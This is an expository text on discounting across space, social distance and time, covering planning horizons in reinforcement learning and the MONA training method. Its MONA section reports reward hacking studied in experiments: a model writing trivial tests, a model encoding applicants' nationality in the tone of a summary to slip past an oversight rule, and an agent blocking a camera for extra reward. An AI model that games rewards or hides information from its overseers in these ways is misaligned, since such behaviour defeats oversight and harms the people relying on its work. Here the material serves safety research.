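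In *An Introduction to Spatial Discounting*, Perrings and Hannon (2001) draw a parallel between discounting over time and discounting over space. Growth of the capital stock justifies a positive discount rate over time, and the way environmental effects disperse may justify one over space. If smoke from a mill halves in strength with every kilometre, a house three kilometres away gets an eighth of it. A weight of 1/8 is then correct for smoke measured at the chimney, but applying it to smoke measured at the house would count the dispersal twice.

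An agent's influence and concern can also depend on borders instead of distance. Baum and Easterling (2010), in *Space-Time Discounting in Climate Change Adaptation*, discuss the Commonwealth's help for member countries adapting to climate change. The Commonwealth may favour members because it cares more about them, or because its institutions make it more effective there. Better institutions elsewhere would remove only the second reason.

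### The forester's choice over space

A forester with γ = 0.93 gets 10 units from felling now. A harvest of 30 in twenty years is worth 30 × 0.93^20, or about 7.0, so a forester who considers only the timber fells at once. Now suppose felling also causes 6 units of immediate damage in the valley. Let w be the weight the forester gives to a unit of damage there, compared with a unit of the forester's own income. If the valley will have a flood bank within twenty years, the later harvest does no damage and the forester should wait when

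10 − 6w < 7.0, so w > 0.5.

In other words, the forester fells only by counting personal income at least twice as heavily as a stranger's loss.

Without the flood bank, waiting merely postpones the damage. The threshold then depends on whether the forester also discounts the valley's losses for time.

| If the forester waits | Value of felling now | Value of waiting | Forester waits if |
|---|---|---|---|
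| A flood bank prevents the damage | 10 − 6w | 7.0 | w is above 0.50 |
| The damage comes in year 20, discounted at γ = 0.93 | 10 − 6w | 7.0 − 1.4w | w is above 0.65 |
| The damage comes in year 20, with no discount for time | 10 − 6w | 7.0 − 6w | Never |

In the last row, more concern for the valley does not favor waiting, because the damage counts equally against waiting and felling now. Leaving the trees standing forever would prevent the flood but is worth nothing to the forester, while felling now is worth at least 4 even when w is 1.

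The forester could instead calculate w from distance, reducing it by a further 5% of its value with each kilometre. A village 10 kilometres away would have a weight of 0.60, and one 20 kilometres away a weight of 0.36. With the flood bank due to be built, the forester would delay felling above the nearer village but fell now above the farther one, though the same number of people would lose the same amount in each.

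### What people pay to protect distant places

Hannon examined geographic discounting in 1994. In 2001, Perrings and Hannon reported that decision makers tend to give less weight to environmental side effects that are farther away in space or time. In *Spatial discounting of ecosystem services*, Yamaguchi and Shah describe ample evidence that the value people place on an ecosystem's benefits declines with distance, but they find little welfare theory to explain it.

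Willingness to pay is hard to interpret because several reasons for discounting affect it at once. Suppose a day at a lake is worth $20 to anyone who goes, and the round trip costs $0.20 per kilometre between home and the lake. Someone 10 kilometres away gains $18 from a visit, and someone 90 kilometres away gains $2. The second person has reason to pay only a ninth as much to keep the lake open, even if both care about it equally. A survey could come closer to measuring concern by asking about something nobody visits, such as a rare fish in a closed reserve.

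People can also be attached to a particular place. *Spatial discounting, place attachment, and environmental concern*, by Zia, Norton and colleagues, treats spatial discounting as one part of a broader sense of place. An emigrant may care more about a village on another continent than about the next street, and a curve that falls steadily with distance cannot describe that preference.

### Monkeys that wait but do not walk

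Animal experiments can test travel more cleanly because the researcher controls the distance and the food. In *Will Travel for Food*, Stevens, Rosati and colleagues (2005) compared four cotton-top tamarins with four common marmosets. Each monkey chose between a box with a few food pellets 35 cm away and a box with three times as many, which was moved in seven steps from 35 to 245 cm away. At each distance, the monkey first had eight trials with only one option available, so that it could learn what each box held. The next day it made eight free choices. When it touched a pellet, the experimenter closed the other box by remote control.

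The monkeys took the larger pile in 96.1% of trials when both piles were 35 cm away, but in only 68.8% when the larger pile was 245 cm away. The marmosets accounted for the decline, choosing the larger pile less often at 210 and 245 cm, while the tamarins preferred it at every distance. Doubling both piles, from one against three pellets to two against six, did not significantly change either species' choices.

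An earlier experiment had ranked the two species in the opposite order. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys*, gave six tamarins and five marmosets a choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. The marmosets waited an average of 14.4 seconds for six pellets, while the tamarins waited 7.9 seconds.

If distance mattered only because of the time it takes to cross, marmosets should have travelled farther than tamarins, because they are more patient. They ran more slowly than the tamarins, but still reached the farthest box in much less than 14.4 seconds. A marmoset that is indifferent between two pellets now and six after 14.4 seconds has a hyperbolic discount rate of 0.14 per second. Six pellets after a five-second trip would be worth 3.5 immediate pellets to it, which is more than two, so it should make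 the trip. A similar calculation by Stevens and colleagues, using the measured travel times, predicted that marmosets would always choose the larger pile.

Something besides delay must therefore have discouraged them. Stevens and colleagues suggest the energy needed to travel and the risk of meeting a predator. They also note that wild marmosets wait for sap to seep from trees and travel about 700 metres a day, while tamarins hunt scattered insects and travel about 1,700 metres.

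The sample was small, with only eight monkeys, and all were tested at the distances in the same order, so a change over successive sessions could look like an effect of distance. Further tests made it unlikely that the marmosets were full or could not see which pile was larger. The tamarins provide no evidence against delay alone as the explanation, because they showed no spatial discounting over these distances.

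*Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* describes a test of 20 wild toutouwai, a New Zealand songbird. Seven of them took a poorer food item when a better one was just 10 cm farther away, about 0.1 seconds of extra travel, although they strongly preferred the better item when both were equally near. If the better item was worth twice as much, delay alone could explain this only with a discount rate k of at least 10 per second, which means a reward one second away would lose at least 91% of its value. The other 13 birds would go an average of 36 cm farther for the better food, and the farthest any of them went was 90 cm. The seven may have judged the extra trip not worth making, or may have been unable to resist the nearer food.

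Free-ranging rhesus monkeys also discounted apple slices steeply over a few metres, according to Dartmouth's *Steep Spatial Discounting by Free-Ranging Rhesus Macaques*. The paper notes that the experimenters may have unsettled the monkeys, so their choices may not show how they forage when left alone.

### Can distance reduce to delay?

*A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (2025) argues that the brain derives its idea of space from its experience of time. It relies on the successor representation, a table of how often an agent starting in each place can expect to visit every other place, with later visits discounted. Let T hold the probabilities of moving from one place to another in a single step. The table is then

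M = I + γT + γ^2 T^2 + … = (I − γT)^(−1),

where I, the identity matrix, counts the agent's visit to the place where it starts. A visit r steps away has a weight of γ^r, which equals e^(−kr) when k = −ln γ. This is exponential discounting with distance in place of delay. The article adds that a brain with many cells, each using a different γ, could average them into a roughly hyperbolic curve over distance, as Sozou's agent did over time.

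The two quantities match because the agent moves one place per step, so five places away is also five steps away. According to the article, no study has explicitly tested this link between space and time. But it cites evidence that cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, respond both to an animal's location and to the delay before a larger reward.

The marmosets' choices contradict the simplest version of the model, in which only the number of steps matters. To fit those choices, the model must also penalize movement. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 can get 1 unit of food one step away or 3 units seven steps away. Discounted for delay, these are worth 0.95 and 2.10, so the agent should go for the 3. If each step of walking also carries a penalty of 0.25, the values fall to 0.70 and 0.59, and the agent takes the 1. It would still wait seven steps for the 3 if it could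 sit still, so, like the marmosets, it is patient when waiting but reluctant to travel.

The effort of walking, not the delay alone, changes the decision, though one could still call the choice temporal because the agent discounts every cost and reward by its date. The theory also covers only places an agent might go. The forester never travels to the valley, and the flood follows at once, so there is no delay from which to calculate the flood's weight.

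### Discounting by social distance

A flood's victims may be near in kilometres and still be strangers. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how generosity changes with closeness. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and made hypothetical choices between money for themselves and $75 for the person at position N. The amount they would give up declined as a hyperbola:

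v = V/(1 + kN).

V is the amount at zero social distance, and a higher k means generosity falls faster with distance. The formula treats the gap between the first and second person on the list as equal to the gap between the 80th and 81st, so the shape of the curve partly reflects the use of ranks.

In China, *What Makes You Generous?* found a k of 0.074 for people raised in cities and 0.044 for people raised in the countryside. On these curves, the urban group gives the tenth person on the list a weight of 57% and the hundredth 12%, while the rural group gives them 69% and 19%. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* describes this decline in weight as reliable across settings and cultures, but also reports that extraordinary altruists give distant people more weight than others do.

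Some of this generosity may come from expecting a favour in return. *Social Discounting under Risk* cites one experiment in which people gave friends 52% more than strangers, and another in which they still gave friends 35% more after the researchers controlled for reciprocity. Reciprocity therefore does not explain all of the difference.

Gifts of money may be a poor guide to how people weigh harm. *Social discounting of pain* describes experiments in which participants endured pain to spare an anonymous person they would never deal with again, and even paid more to relieve another participant's pain than similar pain of their own. This is the opposite of what social discounting would predict if it applied to pain. Someone who gives little weight to a stranger's $75 may still care much more about the flooding of a stranger's home.

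Delay can also change how much weight an agent gives other people. In two experiments with hypothetical money, *Future altruism* found less social discounting when both outcomes were delayed. A forester with this tendency might abandon a plan even if they discount time exponentially. Ten years before the trees are ready, the forester might give the valley a weight of 0.6 and plan to leave the trees standing until the flood bank is finished. If that weight has fallen to 0.4 by the time the trees are ready, the forester will fell them without waiting for the flood bank.

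### Influence in a network of agents

In a network of learning agents, distance is the number of links between two agents. A city's traffic lights form such a network if each one controls its own junction. A light rewarded for reducing delays across the whole city has trouble learning which changes it caused, while one rewarded only for shortening its own queue may push traffic onto its neighbours. Tianshu Chu and colleagues trained networks of traffic lights using a compromise, a spatial discount factor called α. Each agent multiplies another agent's reward by α once for each link between them. At α = 0 it counts only its own reward, and at α = 1 it counts everyone's equally.

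Guannan Qu, Adam Wierman and Na Li studied how much agents in a network can affect one another. Suppose each agent's next state depends only on its own action, its own current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Each agent chooses its action based on its own state, and receives a reward between 0 and r_max that depends on that state and action.

Now change the starting state of one agent and ask what happens to another agent κ links away. After one step, the change can have reached the first agent's neighbours, after two steps their neighbours, and so on. The distant agent's expected rewards are therefore the same as before until step κ. From then on, each can change by at most r_max, so the discounted sum can change by at most

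γ^κ r_max + γ^(κ+1) r_max + … = γ^κ r_max/(1−γ).

An agent can earn at most r_max/(1−γ). If influence moves one link per step, a change κ links away takes κ steps to reach the agent, so it can alter at most a share γ^κ of that maximum. For a change 20 links away, the limit is 12% at γ = 0.9 and 82% at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent has to consider a wider area because it gives more weight to later effects. If influence moves three links per step, the limit shrinks about a third as fast with each link.

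This result lets an agent estimate its own value from nearby states and ignore the rest. On a square grid, each junction has 13 junctions within two links, including itself. If each has two possible states, the agent has 8,192 combinations to consider, instead of about 10^30 for a grid of 100 junctions. But the guarantee is weak at such short range. At γ = 0.9, a change three links away could in principle alter the agent's value by up to 73% of the maximum, and this limit falls below 1% only at 44 links. Real effects often weaken as they spread, so a small neighbourhood may work better than the limit implies.

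### What a local objective misses

An agent may have little effect on any one distant agent but a large effect on all of them together. On a large square grid, 4κ junctions lie κ links away. At γ = 0.9, the limits for all the other junctions add up to 360 times the limit for the junction where the change began, and its four neighbours contribute only 3.6 of that 360. These limits are upper bounds, so the actual effects may be smaller, but many small effects far away could together outweigh a large one nearby. On an infinite network, the sum of the limits may be infinite.

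Suppose a traffic light can release a queue early. This saves 5 minutes of waiting at its own junction and adds 2 minutes at each of the next four along the road, so total waiting rises by 3 minutes. A light with a purely local objective releases the queue. With a spatial discount factor, it counts the added waiting as

2(α + α^2 + α^3 + α^4).

This is 6.2 minutes at α = 0.9, so the light holds the queue, but 4.7 at α = 0.8, so it releases it.

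A low α may still be useful in training if distant rewards make it harder for the light to learn what its own actions do. The designer should then judge the trained lights by total waiting time, much as Jiang and colleagues judge a policy with a short planning horizon by its long-run results. But lowering α because a light has little influence on distant junctions counts that influence twice, since the 2 minutes added at each junction already measure it.

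### Cowen and Parfit's comparison

In *Against the Social Discount Rate*, Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit (1992) used distance in space to argue against giving later effects less weight merely because they are later. Parfit had already questioned discounting the remote effects of public policies, such as possible accidental deaths from escaped radiation, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*.

Cowen and Parfit accept that distance in time often goes along with things that matter morally, such as uncertainty and weaker family ties. Distance in space does too, since people tend to live near their families, pupils and fellow citizens. Yet nobody concludes that the moral importance of an effect should fall by some percentage per kilometre. At 1%, one death next door would count for as much as 152 deaths 500 kilometres away. Cowen and Parfit think a discount rate per year is no better justified.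 An agent should weigh uncertainty and special ties directly, because a rate based on distance or date gives the wrong answer whenever those factors don't track distance or date.

The comparison will not persuade someone who is also willing to discount for distance in space. That person would have to accept that the valley's losses matter less if the village moves ten kilometres downstream, even with the same people and the same flood.

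Another reply is that time differs from space because investments grow. Money saved today may triple in fifty years, while sending it somewhere else does not increase it. This growth is a reason to discount later money, but not later suffering.

### Special obligations

Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, defends a form of pure time preference based on relationships. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not think that other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, people alive now may care most about the next generation, which includes their children, and less about each generation after it. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship. Relationships justify the discount, and time is only a rough proxy for them, so the argument does not support a discount per kilometre. It could justify favouring a sister overseas over a stranger nearby.

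Parfit had objected that special relationships make no difference when an act inflicts grave harm. Mogensen answers with a case where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto one. Someone who would normally divert it might think it wrong to do so if the one were their own child. The example supports his claim that relationships affect the ethics of harm, but it does so by giving the child extra protection, which leaves in place the valley residents' ordinary claim not to be flooded.

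Mogensen also replies that large policies change which people are born. Someone alive in three centuries might not have existed under a different climate policy, so on some views the policy actually adopted has not harmed them. The forester cannot use this defence, because the people in the valley already exist.

Parfit also objected that partiality adds to the concern an agent owes everyone, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. The weights therefore have to level off, but a constant discount rate keeps shrinking them toward zero. Mogensen accepts that the rate must decline, even though society may then reverse its earlier plans. He thinks time consistency may be a fair demand on one person, but not on a society whose members and loyalties change.

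Discounting has to level off, which rules out some rates that look modest. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a unit of wellbeing today counts for as much as 1,710 units in 500 years. An agent that applies this weight to its descendants, and never ranks them below living strangers, must be willing to put one person close to it ahead of 1,710 strangers alive now. Mogensen considers that excessive clan loyalty.

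Kinship also gives no reason to discount for time when the choice is between strangers living at different dates. Many people in rich countries are unrelated both to those now living in poor countries and to those who will live there in a century, so kinship doesn't help them choose between paying for health care there today and cutting emissions to benefit later inhabitants. Kinship would also give each person a different set of weights, while economists who assess climate policy want one discount rate for everybody.

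To recover a common rate, Mogensen proposes treating everyone now alive as the decision maker. In his example, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger called Zoya are drowning. The two parents can save exactly two of them, but only by acting together. Neither parent individually has a reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Likewise, all living people together may have more reason to care about the next generation, which consists of their children, than about later ones.

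If this argument works, it supports discounting over time but counts against discounting over space. The families in the valley belong to the group of living people as much as the forester does, and their children are among the group's children. The group therefore has no reason based on kinship to give their losses less weight. Mogensen intends the idea for problems such as climate change that require global coordination, but a forester deciding about one stand of trees is not acting for humanity. He leaves open whether the group consists of individuals or states, and whether it must itself be an agent to have such reasons.

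## Short horizons: what they miss and when they help

An exponential discounter keeps to its plans unless it learns something new, but it may not look far enough ahead when making them. If it cares little about the future, it is still following its own goals, even if this harms other people. If it cares about the future but plans over a short horizon, it does worse by its own standard. Below, γ is the discount factor used to evaluate outcomes, and γ' is a lower one that the agent plans with.

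### Investment, late costs and shared stocks

Suppose a machine costs 20 units and earns 1 unit at every later step. At the time of purchase, these earnings are worth γ'/(1−γ'), which is 9 at γ' = 0.9 and 99 at γ' = 0.99. An agent that plans with γ' = 0.9 therefore refuses the machine at every step. If the true discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent has given up a net gain of 79 units.

A short horizon also favours choices whose costs come late. Suppose a company can dispose of its waste safely for 100 units now, or store it in drums that will leak in 30 years and cost 1,000 units to clean up. The discounted cost of the cleanup is 42 units at γ' = 0.9 and 740 at γ' = 0.99, so the company pays for safe disposal only if it has the longer horizon. An agent with a moving window of 20 years would ignore the leak completely.

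Each user of a shared resource bears only part of the later loss from using it. Suppose a stock of fish grows by 5% a year, so catching one more fish now reduces the catch in every later year by 0.05 fish. A sole owner, who bears all of that loss, values it at 0.05 × 99, or 4.95 fish, if γ' = 0.99, and leaves the fish in the water. At γ' = 0.9, the owner values the loss at only 0.45 fish and catches the fish now.

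If ten boats share the loss equally, a boat with γ' = 0.99 counts only its own share of the loss, 0.495, and catches the fish. It would leave the fish only if its γ' were above 0.995. Patience alone may therefore not protect a shared stock, but it affects whether an agreement can. The ten boats would gain from a binding limit on their catch at γ' = 0.99, but at γ' = 0.9 they would all prefer to fish the stock out.

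### The horizon effect

A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may delay a loss instead of avoiding it. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. Suppose the program cannot save its bishop, which is worth three pawns, and the opponent will take it on the fourth move from now, counting both sides' moves. The program can offer either of two pawns in a way that forces the opponent to capture at once. Each offer delays the loss of the bishop by two moves.

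| Search depth | Score with no pawn offered | One offered | Two offered | Total the program loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | −3 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| 6 moves | −3 | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| 8 moves | −3 | −4 | −5 | 3 |

At a depth of four, offering one pawn pushes the bishop's capture to move six, outside the search, so the program appears to lose only that pawn. Two moves later it faces the same choice and offers the other pawn, then loses the bishop anyway. At a depth of six, the program plans to offer both pawns, but after offering the first it finds that the second cannot push the capture out of range, so it gives up the bishop. It needs a depth of eight to give up the bishop immediately.

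The sharp cutoff causes this mistake. With γ' = 0.9 and no cutoff, delaying the bishop's capture from move four to move six would reduce the discounted loss from 1.97 to 1.59. That reduction is smaller than the discounted loss of 0.81 from giving up a pawn on move two, so the program would keep its pawns.

A planner can also search a few steps ahead and then add an estimate of the final position's long-term value. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested such a planner on a simulated control task. Planning five steps ahead did much better than planning one, but nine steps eventually did no better than five. The method depends on the accuracy of the estimate. For example, a chess program that values a doomed bishop at three pawns will still try to delay its capture.

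For some decisions, a fairly short plan loses nothing. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, calls a planning horizon a forecast horizon if the best decisions for the current period stay the best whatever prices follow. Suppose the owner of a full battery can sell its charge for 30 today or 50 tomorrow. An owner whose plan covers only today sells now, while one whose plan also covers tomorrow waits. Two days are enough for today's decision because no later price can make waiting wrong. Anyone who sold today and wanted a full battery tomorrow night would have to buy the charge back at 50.

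### How much a short horizon can lose

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R and the agent's model of the world is accurate. Jiang and colleagues show that planning with γ' when the true factor is γ costs at most

R/(1−γ) − R/(1−γ') = R(γ−γ')/((1−γ)(1−γ')).

The left-hand side is R times the difference between the two effective horizons. With γ = 0.99, γ' = 0.9 and R = 1, the loss is at most 100 − 10 = 90, out of a maximum value of 100. Raising γ' to 0.95 lowers this limit to 80, and raising γ' to 0.98 lowers it to 50.

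Actual losses can come close to this limit. Suppose an agent must choose between a stream that gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, and another that gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ' = 0.9, the streams are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent takes the early one. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses 86.4 by that choice.

In other problems, a short horizon does no harm. For example, if an action affects only the next reward, an agent with γ' = 0 chooses as well as one that plans further ahead. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and of how actions change the state that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

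### Taking more risk when few steps remain

A short horizon can also make an agent reckless when it has little left to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose budget grows with rewards and shrinks with losses. The agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero, but it bears no loss beyond what it had left.

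In their main example, an AI assistant's budget is the satisfaction its user has built up during a conversation. The user leaves if it runs out. The assistant can choose among three replies:

| Reply | Possible results | Average result | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Gain 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of gaining 10, 10% of losing 20 | 7 | 8 |
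| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of gaining 10, 5% of losing 100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With one reply left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because it can lose only 10 of the possible loss of 100. If its budget were large enough for it to bear the whole loss, it would give the moderate answer.

If the assistant runs out of budget when many replies remain, it also loses everything it could have earned later. At low budgets, it stops giving the very detailed answer once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 replies. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. One successful detailed answer adds as much to the budget as ten requests for more detail, so it saves nine replies, each of which could later earn about 7, for a total of 63. But with T replies left, it also carries a 5% chance of losing about 7 per reply. That is an expected loss of 0.35T, which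 equals the gain of 63 at T = 180.

The change comes much sooner in a second example, a coin game that starts with a budget of 1. In each round, a silver coin pays 1 for certain, while a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose 10. An agent that always takes silver ends with 1 + T after T rounds. One that starts with gold and then takes silver ends with 10 + T half the time and with nothing otherwise, for an average of (10 + T)/2. Over three rounds, starting with gold averages 6.5, compared with 4 for always taking silver. Over ten rounds, it averages 10, compared with 11. The two plans are equal at eight rounds.

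Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the coin game to five language models. Over ten rounds, all five started with silver. Over three rounds, the three models designed to reason before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) started with gold, and the other two started with silver. When told to answer quickly, the three reasoning models switched to silver. The researchers present these results as an illustration, not a statistical test. The results suggest that better planning over a short horizon can increase risk-taking, because the agent has to notice that its losses are limited before it will take the risk.

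The person who employs the agent may have to bear losses beyond the agent's budget. Penalising the bad outcome more heavily won't help, since an assistant with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. The designer can instead reward an alternative that cannot lead to the bad outcome, if the agent has one. In the one-reply example, adding more than 8 to the reward for asking for more detail makes asking the best choice. The designer can also lengthen the horizon, but this requires more computation.

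### When a shorter horizon does better

So far the agent has known how its actions affect the world. When it has to estimate this from data, a shorter planning horizon can reduce overfitting. Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most

R(γ−γ')/((1−γ)(1−γ')) + (2R/(1−γ')^2) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1−δ. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ', given the known rewards.

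The first term is the bias from planning over too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as γ' rises to γ. The second is the estimation error, which grows with γ'. It contains 1/(1−γ') twice because an error in the agent's model can recur at every step, and each time it can distort a future value as large as R/(1−γ').

Π also grows with γ'. At γ' = 0, assuming no ties, the only policy that can be optimal takes the highest immediate reward in every state. For γ' close enough to 1, at least A^(S−2) policies can be optimal under some model. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

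The table applies the formula to a problem of this size, with γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, it sets Π to 1,024 throughout.

| γ' | Bias | Estimation error, n = 10,000 | Total | Estimation error, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 0.02 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 20.9 | 100.9 | 2.1 | 82.1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 522 | 52 | 52 |

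Of these four settings, 0.9 has the lowest limit with 10,000 observations and 0.99 has the lowest with a million. No policy can lose more than 100, so any limit above that is useless. The formula explains the tradeoff, but it is too loose to be used for choosing γ' for a small data set.

Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99. For each problem, they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, with ten random actions per run. They estimated a model from each data set, found the best policy at several values of γ', and measured how well each policy did in the true problem. The best γ' rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of two or three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100.

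Short horizons suit these problems because each action leads at random to one of five states, so the effects of a single choice probably fade within a few steps. In a problem like buying the machine, where an early cost brings income over a long period, a two-step horizon would do badly however little data the agent had.

A second experiment used an accurate model of RockSample, a standard test problem with episodes lasting hundreds of steps. The model was too large to search completely, so the planner had to sample possible futures. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

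A designer can choose γ' by splitting the data, finding policies with one part, and using the true γ to score them on a model built from the other. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this method came close to the best fixed γ' for every amount of data. The method can still favour short-sighted policies when the part used for scoring is small.

More recent work finds a similar limit in larger learned models. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon of an agent on four simulated control tasks while keeping its trained models fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the agent did 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the four tasks than at its usual 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. *HaM-World* attributes this to prediction errors that build up along a longer plan. The agent observes the real state and plans again after every step, so it does not need an accurate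 forecast 20 steps ahead.

*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes the horizon beyond which more information adds no profit when forecasts are perfect from the horizon that works best when forecasts are uncertain. A designer who uses the first with poor forecasts may be planning too far ahead.

### Training AI systems to be myopic

Some researchers deliberately shorten an AI system's horizon for safety. A system trained on rewards over many steps may learn to use an early action to set up a later reward in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it multi-step when it requires at least two actions.

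MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

r_MONA = r_I + r_A.

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. Training ignores all later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The overseer gives approval without observing what the action leads to, so an action that sets up a later hack gets no reward from the hack's success. The system can still behave far-sightedly, because the approval reflects the overseer's expectations about the future.

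Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn a reward of 0.1 whether thorough or trivial, but the program earns 0.9 if the tests are trivial and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step on the total reward, which is 1.0 with trivial tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 either way, so the system has no reason to make them trivial.

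Farquhar and colleagues tested this task and two others. In each, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave both the same feedback.

- **Writing code.** Ordinary training led a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to write correct but overly simple tests. MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Reviewing loans.** The model first had to summarise an application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
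- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task once it detects a box in the hole. By blocking the camera, the agent can push in a second box. That is worth the trouble unless it takes more than 100 extra steps, so an agent with a long horizon learns to do it. An agent trained with MONA did not.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for the camera task from data released with the original study. An ordinary neural-network agent ended up hacking the reward 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these rates were 0% and 99.9%.

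### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way, because it cannot discover a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that top players first thought was a blunder but that later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. They therefore recommend MONA when the measured reward is unreliable and an undetected failure would be serious. In 2025, they thought existing systems probably did not need it.

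The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected output. Designers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which may be difficult with very capable systems. Removing the incentive for a multi-step hack also doesn't guarantee that the model won't carry one out. The model may have learned habits or goals in other training, or may find the first half of a hack by accident because that half also earns a high immediate reward.

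Extending the horizon slightly is a possible compromise. In the camera task, longer horizons often improved performance but also made hacking more likely. A longer horizon can also reduce the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that considers one reward earns a total of 91, while an agent that considers two earns −91, because the choice that looks best over two steps leads to a bad result at the third.

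### When foresight has to come from the overseer

MONA moves the problem of foresight from the agent to the overseer. If the overseer cannot tell that an access road will lead to a better harvest, the agent has no reason to build one. But the overseer does not have to work out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn from the resulting state, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. At each step, the agent chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

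Approval can also be imperfect. With noise added to the approval in the camera task, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

A more serious difficulty arises when the overseer is shown what happens, which is the most obvious way to improve its foresight. In one version of the loan task, a fixed model made the decision from each summary, and the researchers based approval on the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on it. Even a forecast can cause this problem. If the overseer relies on a prediction market, traders may notice the hidden nationality and expect a high score, which rewards the agent for hiding it. At the extreme, basing all approval on the final result recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

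Heath tested approval from a learned model, which is closer to what a large system would need. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour or of a hack, and the difference between their estimates served as approval. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack it. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and attributes the poor performance to too little training. Longer runs could show whether an agent that learns the task from this kind of approval also learns to block the camera.

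## Very long horizons: postponement, sacrifice and other failures

An agent with a discount factor close to 1 avoids the mistakes of a short horizon but can make others. It may put off a reward for thousands of steps, or give up almost everything now for a tiny permanent gain. An agent that doesn't discount at all may have no best plan.

### Waiting for a reward that keeps growing

Lattimore and Hutter's moving-window agent never collected its reward because it changed its plan at every step. On the same task, an undiscounted agent can also end up with nothing, even though its preferences never change. Suppose acting after t steps pays (t+1)/(t+2), so the reward rises from 1/2 towards 1, and the agent can act only once. An exponential discounter gains from waiting one more step when

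γ(t+2)/(t+3) > (t+1)/(t+2), or (t+2)^2 < 1/(1−γ).

The agent therefore acts once t + 2 reaches the square root of its effective horizon. It waits 2 steps at γ = 0.9, 30 at γ = 0.999 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.999999. An undiscounted agent has no best time to act, because waiting one more step always brings a larger reward, and it never acts if it always waits for the larger reward.

On this task, the agent can avoid postponing forever by settling for slightly less than the most it could get. The reward reaches 0.99 after 98 steps, and waiting longer can add at most 0.01. The designer still has to choose how much reward to give up, since an agent that requires 0.999 waits 998 steps.

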